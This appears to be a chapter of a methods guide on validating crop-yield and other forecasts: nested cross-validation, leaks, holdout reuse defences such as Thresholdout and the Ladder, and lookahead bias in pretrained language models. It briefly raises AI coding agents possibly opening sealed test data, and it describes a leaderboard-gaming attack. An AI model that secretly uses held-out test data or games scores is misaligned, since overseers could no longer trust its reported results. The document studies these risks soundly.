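Meroni, Waldner and colleagues (2021), in *Yield forecasting with machine learning and small data*, applied nesting to whole years. They forecast Algeria's durum wheat, soft wheat and barley yields at the start of each month from December to July. Their data covered 17 seasons, from 2002 to 2018, with 340 to 408 province-years per crop.

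They held out each season in turn. Within the other 16, they again held out one at a time, so each candidate trained on 15 seasons and predicted the sixteenth. They then retrained the best candidate on all 16 and predicted the outer season. For random forests they tried 252 combinations of settings, which takes

17 · (16 · 252 + 1) = 68,561

rounds of training for each crop, month and set of inputs, even before any automatic selection of inputs.

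The best models predicted national yields during the season with a typical error of 0.16 to 0.20 tonnes per hectare, or 13% to 14% of the mean yield. They always beat the simple baselines, though sometimes by too little to matter in practice. Up to 60% of the machine-learning models did worse than the baselines.

Meroni and colleagues chose among configurations, meaning combinations of algorithm and input options, outside the inner loop. They ran the nested procedure separately for each of up to 144 configurations per crop and month, then picked the best ones by their outer scores. A typical error computed from 17 national forecasts has a standard error of about 17% of its value. If the configurations were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 144 would on average look about 14% more accurate than it is. The true bias was probably smaller, since many configurations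 were clearly worse than others, but it could explain some of the narrower leads over the baselines. Choosing the configuration in the inner loop would remove this bias.

The outer loop also trained on later seasons, which a real forecaster can't do. That probably helped little here, because the team found no significant yield trend nationally or in most provinces.

### The inner split should match the outer one

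When developers hold out whole years or regions for the outer score, tuning with a random inner split is simpler but favors the wrong settings. The outer score is still valid.

Suppose each district's yield is the sum of a season effect, shared by all districts, and a local effect, each with a variance of 0.5. The only input identifies the season but has no real relation to yields. The developers choose between a deep tree, which learns a separate average for every season, and a shallow tree that always predicts the overall average. The table gives the expected squared error.

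| Inner split | Deep tree | Shallow tree | Developers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random districts and seasons | About 0.5 | About 1.0 | Deep |
| Whole seasons | About 1.5 | About 1.0 | Shallow |

Under the random split, the deep tree is trained on other districts' harvests from the same season it is tested on. In a new season, it can only repeat the effect of whichever old season had the most similar input, so its error includes that season's chance effect as well as the new season's. Choosing by the random split therefore selects the tree that will do worse next October.

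Baygin and colleagues make the same point about medical data with several records per patient. If one patient's records fall in different inner folds, the search can favour settings that help the model recognise patients. *Machine learning models for Si nanoparticle growth in nonthermal plasma* (2025), a physics study, used the same criteria to split the data in its inner and outer loops. Preliminary tests had shown that this improved predictions for particle clusters the model had not seen.

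Sweet, Müller and colleagues measured the effect for crops in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* (2023). They used maize yields that the LPJmL crop model had simulated for the world's maize-growing areas, with 37 climate inputs. They set aside the last six years and two regions, leaving about 1.5 million cases. With fixed settings, a random forest had an R² of 0.82 in random cross-validation but 0.40 in the held-out regions during the held-out years.

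They then tuned the forests and selected up to 20 inputs, using six kinds of inner split with 20 folds each. The median R² in new regions and years was 0.37 after tuning with random folds. It was 0.42 both with folds of consecutive years and with folds that grouped cases with similar climates. The forest with fixed settings and all 37 inputs had scored 0.40, so tuning with random folds may have made predictions worse, though each tuned forest also trained on slightly less data.

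The ranking of the inputs may explain this. When the team scored the fixed forest with random folds, sunshine in the third month before sowing was the fifth most important input, but it fell into the bottom third with folds based on climate. Weather that early should have little effect on the simulated crop. Removing that month's weather slightly lowered the scores on the training data but slightly raised them in the held-out regions and years.

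Folds made of large geographical clusters were an exception, leading to much worse models than random folds did, even though the final test included new regions. Sweet and colleagues think the limit of 20 inputs may be partly responsible. Another possible reason is that such clusters differ greatly from one another, which makes the inner score noisy and easy for the search to overfit. Holding out places in the inner split therefore does not always help. The inner split should be about as hard as the real task, which developers can check with the distance matching described in the section on places.

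The choice of split can change the settings for nearly every model in a project. In *Cross-validation matters in species distribution models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mapped suitable habitat for 60 species of goatfish with a method called MaxEnt. They tuned its two settings once with five random folds and once with five folds of spatial blocks. The chosen settings differed for 57 of the 60 species. On average, the models tuned with spatial blocks predicted about 9% more suitable habitat.

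The average score was 0.841 with random folds and 0.752 with spatial ones, on an index from −1 to 1. The higher score doesn't show that random folds chose better settings, because Huang and colleagues had no independent data. They say they can't tell which models would transfer better to new places. A second random split would probably also have changed the settings for some species, so the spatial blocks may not account for all 57 differences.

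### Tuning the maize forecast

The maize developers have 16 seasons from eight regions for development. For a July forecast in districts that already report yields, they can tune with a walk-forward test over seasons 9 to 16. With 20 candidate settings, that takes 8 · 20 = 160 rounds of training. They then fix the setting with the lowest error and score it once on seasons 17 to 20, retraining the model each year on the earlier seasons. They don't need nested cross-validation because they didn't use those last four seasons to choose the setting.

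If they want a rough estimate of the error before they open the test region, they can treat each of seasons 13 to 16 as an outer fold and tune only on earlier seasons. For season 13, the inner test covers seasons 9 to 12, and for season 16 it covers seasons 9 to 15. This takes 22 · 20 + 4 = 444 rounds. If they redesign the model after seeing the outer scores, those become validation scores too.

To extend the July forecast to a region without yield records, they would instead leave out one region at a time and train on earlier seasons from the other seven. If the final test uses a buffer, the inner split needs one too. This search may favour simpler models, because it selects settings that work without any local yields. The ministry would have to either run two models or decide which of the two uses matters more.

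### How much each kind of leak adds

Roth measured selection bias and other leaks on 2,047 public datasets, each a table with a yes-or-no outcome. Half had fewer than about 1,900 rows. For each dataset, Roth ran a clean and a leaky version of the same analysis, with the same five random folds and the same random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). Each leaky version broke one rule, so the difference between its score and the clean version's measures the effect of that leak.

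The score was the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative),

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rise of 0.04 means that the model appears to put four more pairs in every hundred in the right order.

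| What the leaky run did | Average change in AUC | Datasets where AUC rose |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the best of 10 models by test score (peeking) | +0.040 | 92% |
| Kept the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 | 92% |
| Used the test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 | 76% |
| Replaced categories with their average outcome, test cases included | +0.021 | 80% |
| Scaled or otherwise prepared inputs using all the data | At most +0.005 | Varied |
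| Ignored time order, in 14 datasets with real dates | +0.023 | 57% |

Preparing inputs on all the data does little harm because a mean or a range from 1,900 rows barely changes when a fifth of them are removed. Replacing categories with average outcomes can do more harm because it puts the outcomes of the test cases directly into the inputs.

Some of the 0.040 gain from peeking reflects a better model rather than bias, because the leaky run took the best of 10 models while the clean run took one at random. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain is noise at the typical dataset size. That estimate treats the gain from picking the best seed as pure noise, since a different seed shouldn't change a model's true accuracy. However, the gain from the best of 10 seeds was 0.045 in one experiment, and in another it was only 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives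 the same result with every seed. With the 0.016 figure, noise would account for well under half of the gain from peeking.

In a further experiment, the leaky run scored 0.013 higher whether it had 11 algorithms to choose from, five or only one. Roth attributes the gap's failure to grow with more algorithms to correlated errors, which fits the √(1 − ρ) in the formula. But a run with a single algorithm has no choice to make, so at least part of the 0.013 must come from another difference between the two runs.

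The effects changed with the number of rows, as the table of average AUC changes shows.

| Rows | Best of 10 seeds | Peeking | Scaling on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.137 | +0.115 | +0.005 |
| 200 | +0.084 | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| 1,000 | +0.056 | +0.048 | +0.001 |
| 2,000 | +0.059 | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| 5,000 | +0.007 | +0.036 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | +0.005 | +0.039 | 0.000 |

Roth concludes that picking seeds stops mattering at about 5,000 rows. Peeking still adds 0.035 at 100,000 rows, which Roth attributes to real differences between algorithms. The results broadly agree with the formula, in which noise shrinks as the test set grows, but the details don't fit well. Noise proportional to 1/√n should fall by a factor of 6.3 between 50 and 2,000 rows, but the seed effect fell by a factor of only 2.3. Between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, the noise should fall by a factor of 1.6, but the effect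 fell by a factor of eight. The last two rows of the table come from a different, smaller group of datasets, which may explain part of that drop.

The 0.023 rise in AUC from ignoring time order is the least certain figure. To get it, Roth compared a walk-forward test with random splits that had equally small training sets, so that the amount of training data couldn't explain the gap. Only 14 datasets had real dates, and the AUC rose in eight of them. In one of these, a credit-card fraud dataset, ignoring time order added 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full data. In 92 currency datasets, where past prices should predict almost nothing, the average change was −0.006.

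Developers often judge whether one candidate's lead over another is real from a 95% interval based on the spread of scores between folds. In Roth's tests, the usual intervals contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time, because the folds share most of their training data. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by the square root of the number of folds raised this to about 87%. On 31 of 100 datasets, whether logistic regression or a random forest won depended on which of six metrics Roth used. Developers should therefore choose the metric before they see any scores, and either fix the seed or report the average over several seeds.

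Roth's ranking of leaks may not apply to maps and crop forecasts. The main experiments used random splits and treated rows as independent, so they couldn't detect leaks between neighbouring places or within a shared season. Those leaks can have much larger effects than tuning, as in the drop in R² from 0.53 to 0.14 for African forest biomass. Roth tested only one grouped dataset, where ignoring the groups added 0.01.

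The study also excludes images and neural networks. When Roth copied test rows into the training set, the gain was largest for the models best able to memorise single cases, such as unrestricted decision trees. Large networks can memorise too, and image collections often contain near-copies, so the order may be different for them. Selecting inputs before the split also matters more when data have many inputs. It added only 0.001 on ordinary tables, but 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one input for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 on some of them.

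Even for tuning, the number of rows is a poor guide to how much harm peeking can do when the rows depend on each other. The 320 district-seasons in the maize test's new years may hold only as much information as about eight independent cases, so peeking at them could do more harm than it did in Roth's tables of 50 rows.

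## Who holds the test data and how often it may be used

The maize developers planned to score their chosen setting once on seasons 17 to 20. If they keep those seasons' yields on their own computers, nobody else can check that they used them only once. The developers may not be sure themselves, since a colleague could have plotted the whole dataset months earlier. Single use is easier to check if there is a written plan and someone outside the team holds the test data.

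### Scoring once

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for testing weather forecasts meant for farmers in low- and middle-income countries. The steps below combine several of these rules with the usual practice of machine-learning contests, where the organisers keep the test answers.

1. **Write down the test.** Name the places, years, forecast date, metric and baseline, and say how to treat missing yields. The maize plan could specify the typical error over the 80 reporting districts in each of seasons 17 to 20, averaged over the four seasons and compared with a trend line fitted to earlier seasons.
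2. **Hand over the test yields** to someone with no stake in the score, such as the statistics office. Delete the developers' copies, including any averages computed from them.
3. **Rehearse** on a validation season in the same file format, so that crashes and mismatched district names turn up early.
4. **Freeze** the code, settings, random seeds and data vintages, and deposit a dated copy.
5. **Score once.** In a walk-forward test, the developers submit forecasts for season 17, and only then does the custodian release that season's yields for retraining. They repeat this for the other three seasons without changing the design.
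6. **Log every access**, with the date, the person, the code version and what they learned. Looking at a map of the test yields counts.
7. **Report every run in the log**, and how many models the developers compared beforehand.

Companies may not want to publish their code or forecasts. Aitken and colleagues suggest that these companies leave their forecasts with an independent third party or publish a hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone can later confirm that a forecast is the original. But a company could publish hashes of 20 different forecasts and reveal only the best one, so the custodian should also count the hashes.

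Official yields are often public, and when they are, the second step depends on trust. AI agents that write code make that trust harder to justify, because the developers may not know which files an agent opened. The proposed rules require humans to be able to certify that agents didn't misuse the test data, but don't specify how. The simplest way is to keep the test yields off any system the agent can reach.

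### After a bad first result

Suppose the maize model does worse than the trend line. The developers will want to find out why, and almost anything they then change will depend on the test result. They can still correct a mistake if they can show it without using the test yields. For example, if a script read rainfall in inches as millimetres, the error is visible in the input files.

| What the developers want to do | What they may do with the old test data |
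|---|---|
| Rerun after a crash that produced no score | Score again and log both runs |
| Fix a mistake they can show without the test yields | Score again and report both results |
| Change the metric or leave out the drought season | Report the original result alongside the new one |
| Add an input, change a setting or switch models | Use them as validation data, and find new test data |
| Add the test seasons to the training set for next year's forecast | Go ahead, but keep the old score as the published one |

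The third row follows a rule that Aitken and colleagues propose for changes to the definition of the event, the forecast region or the lead time. Forecasters must disclose such a change and give every metric under both definitions. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the definition of a dry spell until their model predicted it well.

New test data must be independent of what the developers have seen. Once the developers have opened seasons 17 to 20 in the eight reporting regions, they can't use the same seasons in the two held-out regions as new test data, because those regions had much of the same weather. To test a redesigned July forecast, they have to wait for harvests from season 21 onward.

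They could have kept seasons 19 and 20 sealed for a second test. But with only two seasons in each test, the multiplier t in the 95% interval for the mean error rises from 3.2 to 12.7, which would make the interval too wide to be of much use in either test. With so few seasons, it is usually better to run a single larger test and accept the result.

### What repeated use does

Picking the best of several test scores exaggerates the winner's accuracy, as the section on tuning showed. The damage can be much greater when developers use each score to build the next model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. A contestant who knows nothing about the task does the following:

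1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each test case, submit the majority answer among the kept lists.

On n test cases, the kept lists are right slightly more than half the time, by about 0.4/√n on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, the final list has an expected accuracy of about

0.5 + 0.225 · √(k/n),

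provided k is well below n. With 4,000 test cases and 1,000 submissions, that is 61%. The best single random list would score only about 52.6%. On any other cases, the final list would still be right half the time.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack using 4,000 labels to compute leaderboard scores and keeping 8,000 others in reserve. An ordinary leaderboard gave the final list of predictions a strongly inflated score, but the list's accuracy on the reserved labels stayed near 50%. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, since the attack works even if organisers round to steps of 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels, or about 0.016 here.

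Developers can do something similar without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random inputs and a random label. They kept the inputs that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could beat 50% on new cases. The holdout result was too high because the holdout set had also been used to choose the inputs, even though checking each input against it seems careful.

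### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets developers study the training set freely but access the holdout set only through queries. A query gives each case a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let A_train and A_hold be the query's average values on the training and holdout sets. The algorithm uses noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

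1. Choose a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. Add noise of scale 2σ to T to get a noisy threshold T̂.
2. For each query, compute A_train and A_hold, and draw new noise η of scale 4σ.
3. If |A_hold − A_train| ≤ T̂ + η, answer with A_train.
4. Otherwise, answer with A_hold + ξ, where ξ is noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by 1 and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

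Suppose the threshold T is 0.04 and the noise is small. If a model is right on 83% of training cases and 81% of holdout cases, the developers get back the training score of 83% and learn only that the two scores are close. If another model scores 90% and 79%, they get a figure near 79% and use up one unit of their budget. The noise limits how much any single holdout case can affect the answers. Without it, developers could design queries that fall right at the threshold and learn the labels of individual cases.

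In the random-label experiment, a version with T = 0.04 and normally distributed noise prevented the overfitting. The accuracy it reported could still be off by up to about 0.04, because it repeats the training score whenever that score is within about 0.04 of the holdout score.

The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. Suppose developers send 20 queries with a budget of 5 and want every answer within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. The paper's main theorem then requires about 5.7 million independent holdout cases. Twenty separate test sets of about 335 cases, one per query, would give the same assurance with about 6,700 cases in total. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in their proof aren't meant for direct use. The algorithm has a theoretical advantage when there are very many queries, because the number it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the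 holdout set, as long as few of them overfit.

Random forests often fit their training sets almost perfectly, so nearly every query about them would use up budget. The theorem allows other estimates in place of A_train, and a cross-validated score would work better. But the theorem also assumes independent cases, and the maize test has very few.

The same paper has a simpler idea that suits small tests better, which is for the custodian to answer only pass or fail. Suppose a useless model fixed in advance has a probability of at most β of passing. After j earlier answers, there are at most 2ʲ possible histories, so the probability that the next model passes by luck is at most 2ʲβ. If the custodian stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was a fail, so there is only one possible history and the probability of a lucky pass in m attempts is at most mβ. These bounds don't require independent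 cases, provided the test is valid for a single model.

In the maize example, the model beat the trend by 0.175 tonnes per hectare, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. This is the probability of a lead at least as convincing if the model were no better than the trend, assuming the four seasons are independent and the differences roughly normal. If the plan had allowed four attempts with only pass-or-fail answers, the developers could multiply the p-value by four and report 0.012. In exchange for the extra attempts, they would not learn how badly a failed model had done.

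### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their own rule for public leaderboards, which only need to show each team's best result. Let Eₜ be the measured error of submission t, Rₜ the error that the leaderboard shows and η a step size. Starting with no displayed score, the leaderboard follows this rule:

- If Eₜ < Rₜ₋₁ − η, show Eₜ rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, keep showing Rₜ₋₁.

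With η = 0.01, a first submission with an error of 0.243 appears as 0.24. A second with an error of 0.236 leaves the displayed error unchanged, because it isn't below 0.24 − η = 0.23. A third with an error of 0.228 is below 0.23, so the displayed error drops to 0.23. Contestants therefore can't exploit small random differences between scores. The displayed error can improve only about 1/η times, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the labels.

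For 20 submissions and a step of 0.05, the paper's theorem requires about 33,000 independent cases to keep the displayed score within 0.1 of the best submission's true error with 95% probability. That is far fewer than Thresholdout's 5.7 million because the Ladder doesn't estimate the error of every submission.

A second version is for organisers who do not know which step size to choose. It requires a submission to beat the previous best by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences in error between the two submissions across the n test cases. This corresponds roughly to a significance test at the 0.15 level, though Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic. The margin is smaller for closely related models because they tend to err on the same cases. For maize forecasts, s/√n should be calculated with each whole season as one case.

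The second version resisted the random-answer attack well. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams through the Ladder, using a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

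The rule has two weaknesses. A contestant with several accounts gets more feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound on the number of test cases needed that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can cause severe overfitting when the test sample is small. Crop forecasters have such small samples, with only a handful of test seasons.

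### How much harm reuse does in practice

Researchers have reused some test sets for years, so others can check whether reuse has inflated the reported accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test set. The table shows some of the models they tested.

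| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Original rank → new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Recht and colleagues think reuse is unlikely to have caused these drops, though some later writers cite them as damage from reuse. If newer models had done well by adapting to the old test images, their lead over older models should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, but each point of improvement on the old images came with 1.7 on the new ones. On both datasets, the models ranked in nearly the same order on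 the old and new images.

They attribute this to the new images being slightly harder. To choose images, they had asked online workers whether each one showed the object in its label, and recorded the share who said yes. They made three new test sets from the same pool of images. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set whose shares matched those of the original images, 3.2 points lower on a set where at least 70% of workers had said yes to each image, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest shares. The models were the same each time, so the choice of images alone moved the average by about 14 points.

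Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the matched set was harder. Recht's team had based each share on about ten workers, so the shares were noisy. Most images in the pool were less clear than ImageNet's, so a new image's high share was more likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom's team showed each image to 40 workers, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

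Reuse could explain some of the remaining drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that reuse caused a roughly equal drop for every model, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Even so, the ImageNet results are good evidence that years of reuse didn't make comparisons between models unreliable.

Kaggle contests show a similar pattern, with exceptions. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test set but bases the final ranking on another part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Roelofs and colleagues found that the public scores predicted the final ranking very well. However, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows contests where the two scores differed widely. In a particle-physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants, the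 team with the best public score finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes this to overfitting, since the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Developers can overfit to a private test set if they repeatedly see their scores on it. By 2024, the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). For a system that solves 30% of such tasks, the standard error of a score on 100 tasks is 4.6 percentage points. If 10,000 such systems had scores with a correlation of 0.75, the highest score would be almost 9 points too high on average. The real systems differed in quality, so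 the true bias was probably smaller.

Recht and colleagues suggest that reuse did so little damage on ImageNet because researchers may in effect follow the Ladder by building only on clear improvements, and because their models may be so similar that few can exploit chance features of the test set. ImageNet also has thousands of test images, while a crop forecast may have four test seasons. The ImageNet results therefore don't justify using the maize test data repeatedly.

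### Two climate projects in 2026

Some test data can't be kept secret because everyone already has them. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, set out a benchmark for climate models that reserves all observations from 2015 onwards for testing. Developers must not use three kinds of data:

- observations from 2015 onwards, including reconstructions of past weather that draw on them;
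- daily results for one future emissions scenario from three existing climate models, which the benchmark uses to test whether machine-learning models can predict those models' futures;
- the reserved evidence about temperature and rainfall in the distant past, such as pollen records.

Each team must submit a model card, a document listing the data it used for training and tuning, and attest that it used none of the forbidden data. The benchmark lists models separately as "non-conforming" if they were trained on observations from 2015 onwards. Models from the latest international comparison project that used those observations in tuning get an asterisk. Teams may tune on the test data only after producing the scores used for comparison.

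The organisers publish the test data, so keeping it out of model development depends on the teams' honesty. Even an honest team that never opens a forbidden file may know how much the world has warmed since 2015 and choose a design that reproduces that warming. The benchmark's best protection is that new observations arrive every year. Watson-Parris and colleagues plan to change part of the test annually, and a model submitted today can't have been tuned to next year's weather.

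A holdout can lose its independence gradually, as a project in India shows. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) combined two AI weather models with historical rainfall records to forecast when the monsoon would begin locally. They chose the combined model's design using data from 2000 to 2024 and held out 1965 to 1978. However, they acknowledge that an earlier comparison using the holdout years had helped them choose the two AI models.

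They think the resulting bias is small because the candidate models had similar skill. This is reasonable, because on average the selection bias can't exceed the winner's lead over the average candidate. The gains were smaller in the holdout years, 1965 to 1978, when the combined model beat every fixed weighted average of its components on only two of the three metrics, compared with all three in 2000 to 2024. Selection bias may explain part of that difference, but the AI models also had less accurate starting conditions for years before weather satellites.

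The rules for farmers' forecasts, which Aitken also helped to write, would require the team to disclose how it used the holdout years and how many models it compared. Readers could then treat 1965 to 1978 as partly validation data. The team's cleanest test came in 2025, when it made live forecasts (discussed further in the section on checking for leaks) for a government programme that reached 38 million farmers, and archived each forecast as it made it. The combined model's Brier score, a measure of probability forecasts, was about 20% better than that of a baseline that used only the usual onset dates, compared with 5% to 10% better in 2000 to 2024. But the baseline was unusually poor in 2025 because the monsoon stalled for more than two weeks, while the combined model was about as accurate as in a typical year.

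## Testing pretrained models that may have seen the test data

Suppose the maize developers give the yields for seasons 17 to 20 to the statistics office and delete their own copies. If they then build their forecast on a large language model trained on news and statistics published in those seasons, they may reintroduce the yields through the model's weights. No custodian can prevent this leak, because it happened when another company trained the model.

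A forecast from a pretrained model therefore has two dates to check: the date of the last input and the training cutoff. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, put both into one formula:

ŷ(τ) = f_θ(τ)(X≤t ; h), where θ(τ) = argmin L(θ ; D≤τ).

X≤t is the input, which ends on the forecast date t, and h is how far ahead the forecast reaches. The weights θ(τ) minimise the loss L on the training data D, which end at the cutoff τ. In-season masking controls t but does not affect τ. The model is a point-in-time model for this forecast only if τ is no later than t. Chen and colleagues give the example of a forecast for January 2010 that uses returns up to December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data up to 2015. The inputs stop before the forecast month, but the weights were trained on data from after it.

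The information that can leak depends on the model's training cutoff. For the 1 July maize forecast of season 18, a model with a June cutoff has no later data to leak. If the cutoff is in September, the training data may include reports of an August drought. If the official yields are published the following March and the cutoff is in April, the training data may also include the yield figures.

A model's training cutoff can be hard to determine. Meta's language model Llama 2 has two cutoffs, September 2022 for its main training and July 2023 for later fine-tuning. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, considers stated cutoffs too vague to rely on and treats only the time after a model's release as safe for testing.

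### Answers from memory

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether Llama 2 would use later information even when told not to. They gave it the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call. Of the answers, 6.8% mentioned "COVID-19", a term that didn't exist at the time of the calls. For Zoom's earnings call on 5 September 2019, the model listed the COVID-19 pandemic as a risk, along with competition as more companies shifted to remote work.

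The second of those risks, more remote work, is harder for a tester to judge because an analyst in 2019 could also have predicted it. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model inferred it or had read about it. Sarkar and Vafa looked for signs that the model had read about later events by repeating the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers for 2019 and 8.0% of those for 2020.

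They also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, even in races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote, which political scientists usually treat as unpredictable. This is weaker evidence of memory than the word "COVID-19" because the biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, and if they were current versions, the text could have revealed the winner.

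Both tests can prove that a leak exists, but neither can rule one out. For example, a model may have learned which companies did well in 2020 even if COVID-19 never appears in its output.

### Measuring recall

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a paper they revised in June 2026, measure how far a model claims to remember each outcome. They give it a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, with no news at all, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Instead of reading the answer, they read the probability the model assigns to each of the three words, and define

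LAP = P(up) + P(down).

Lookahead propensity (LAP) is near 1 when the model picks a direction and near 0 when it declines to answer. On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the name, ticker and date, Llama 3.3 assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test whether it does, Gao and colleagues fit a regression across many companies and dates:

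outcome = a + b · forecast + c · LAP + d · (forecast × LAP) + error.

If d is positive, the forecasts are more accurate where the model remembers more, which suggests that memory contributes to them. One test used forecasts of next-day share returns from news headlines. A one-step rise in the model's rating of a headline was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. When LAP was one standard deviation above average, this effect was 0.067 points larger, an increase of about 32%. For forecasts of companies' investment two quarters ahead, based on earnings calls, the corresponding increase was about 12%. These percentages measure how much the effect varies with recall, not how much of the accuracy comes from memory.

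LAP fell almost to zero immediately after the model's training cutoff in December 2023, which is good evidence that it measures exposure during training. The coefficient d also lost its significance after the cutoff, but this is limited evidence because LAP was near zero for every company, leaving hardly any variation from which to estimate d. The significance of d before the cutoff could also arise because models memorize the most heavily reported events, and headlines about those events may be more informative.

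The method is cheap and requires no retraining. It does require access to the probabilities of individual words, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Changing the date

Eliseev and Seleznev test whether a model can follow an instruction to ignore what it has learned. They give it the current US interest rate, inflation and growth, and ask for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt includes the true date of the statistics, such as 15 May 2005. The other has the same numbers but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. Both contain an instruction not to use any knowledge from after May 2002, three years before the true date. If the model follows the instruction, it has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

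The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt, and used the open-weight models Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps between forecasts under the true and false dates were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic. Given statistics from November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the true date than under the false one, usually because they identified the start of a recession.

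This failure doesn't prove that the models used information from after the forecast date. They could have recognised the recession from events between 2005 and November 2008, which the prompt had told them not to use but a real forecaster would have known about. The answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read for two of the dates rarely referred directly to anything after the forecast date.

A second version of the test moves the knowledge limit up to the forecast date, so that only later information is forbidden. The models failed this version too. In one clear leak, Qwen3 was forecasting inflation from August 2008 and referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. But the second test also detects what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model has been trained on thousands of reports about the economy of 2008, and it will have far less background on the economy it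 has to forecast next year. Its scores on past periods can therefore be too high even if it uses nothing from after the forecast date.

A model can also fail these tests without using later information if it is sensitive to the date itself or to the month. Qwen3's growth forecasts did vary with the season. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this sensitivity by shifting the date within the future and found mostly much smaller differences. A model that passes may still use later information, if it does so equally under both dates. The tests also don't measure how much the leak improves accuracy.

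### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measures the effect on the final score. Language models managed a simulated portfolio of five large technology companies in two six-month periods. The first period fell within the training data of three standard models, and the second came mostly after it. Holding the five shares earned about 25% in both periods. The table gives each strategy's return minus the return from holding the shares, in percentage points.

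| Strategy or model | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Trade at random | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
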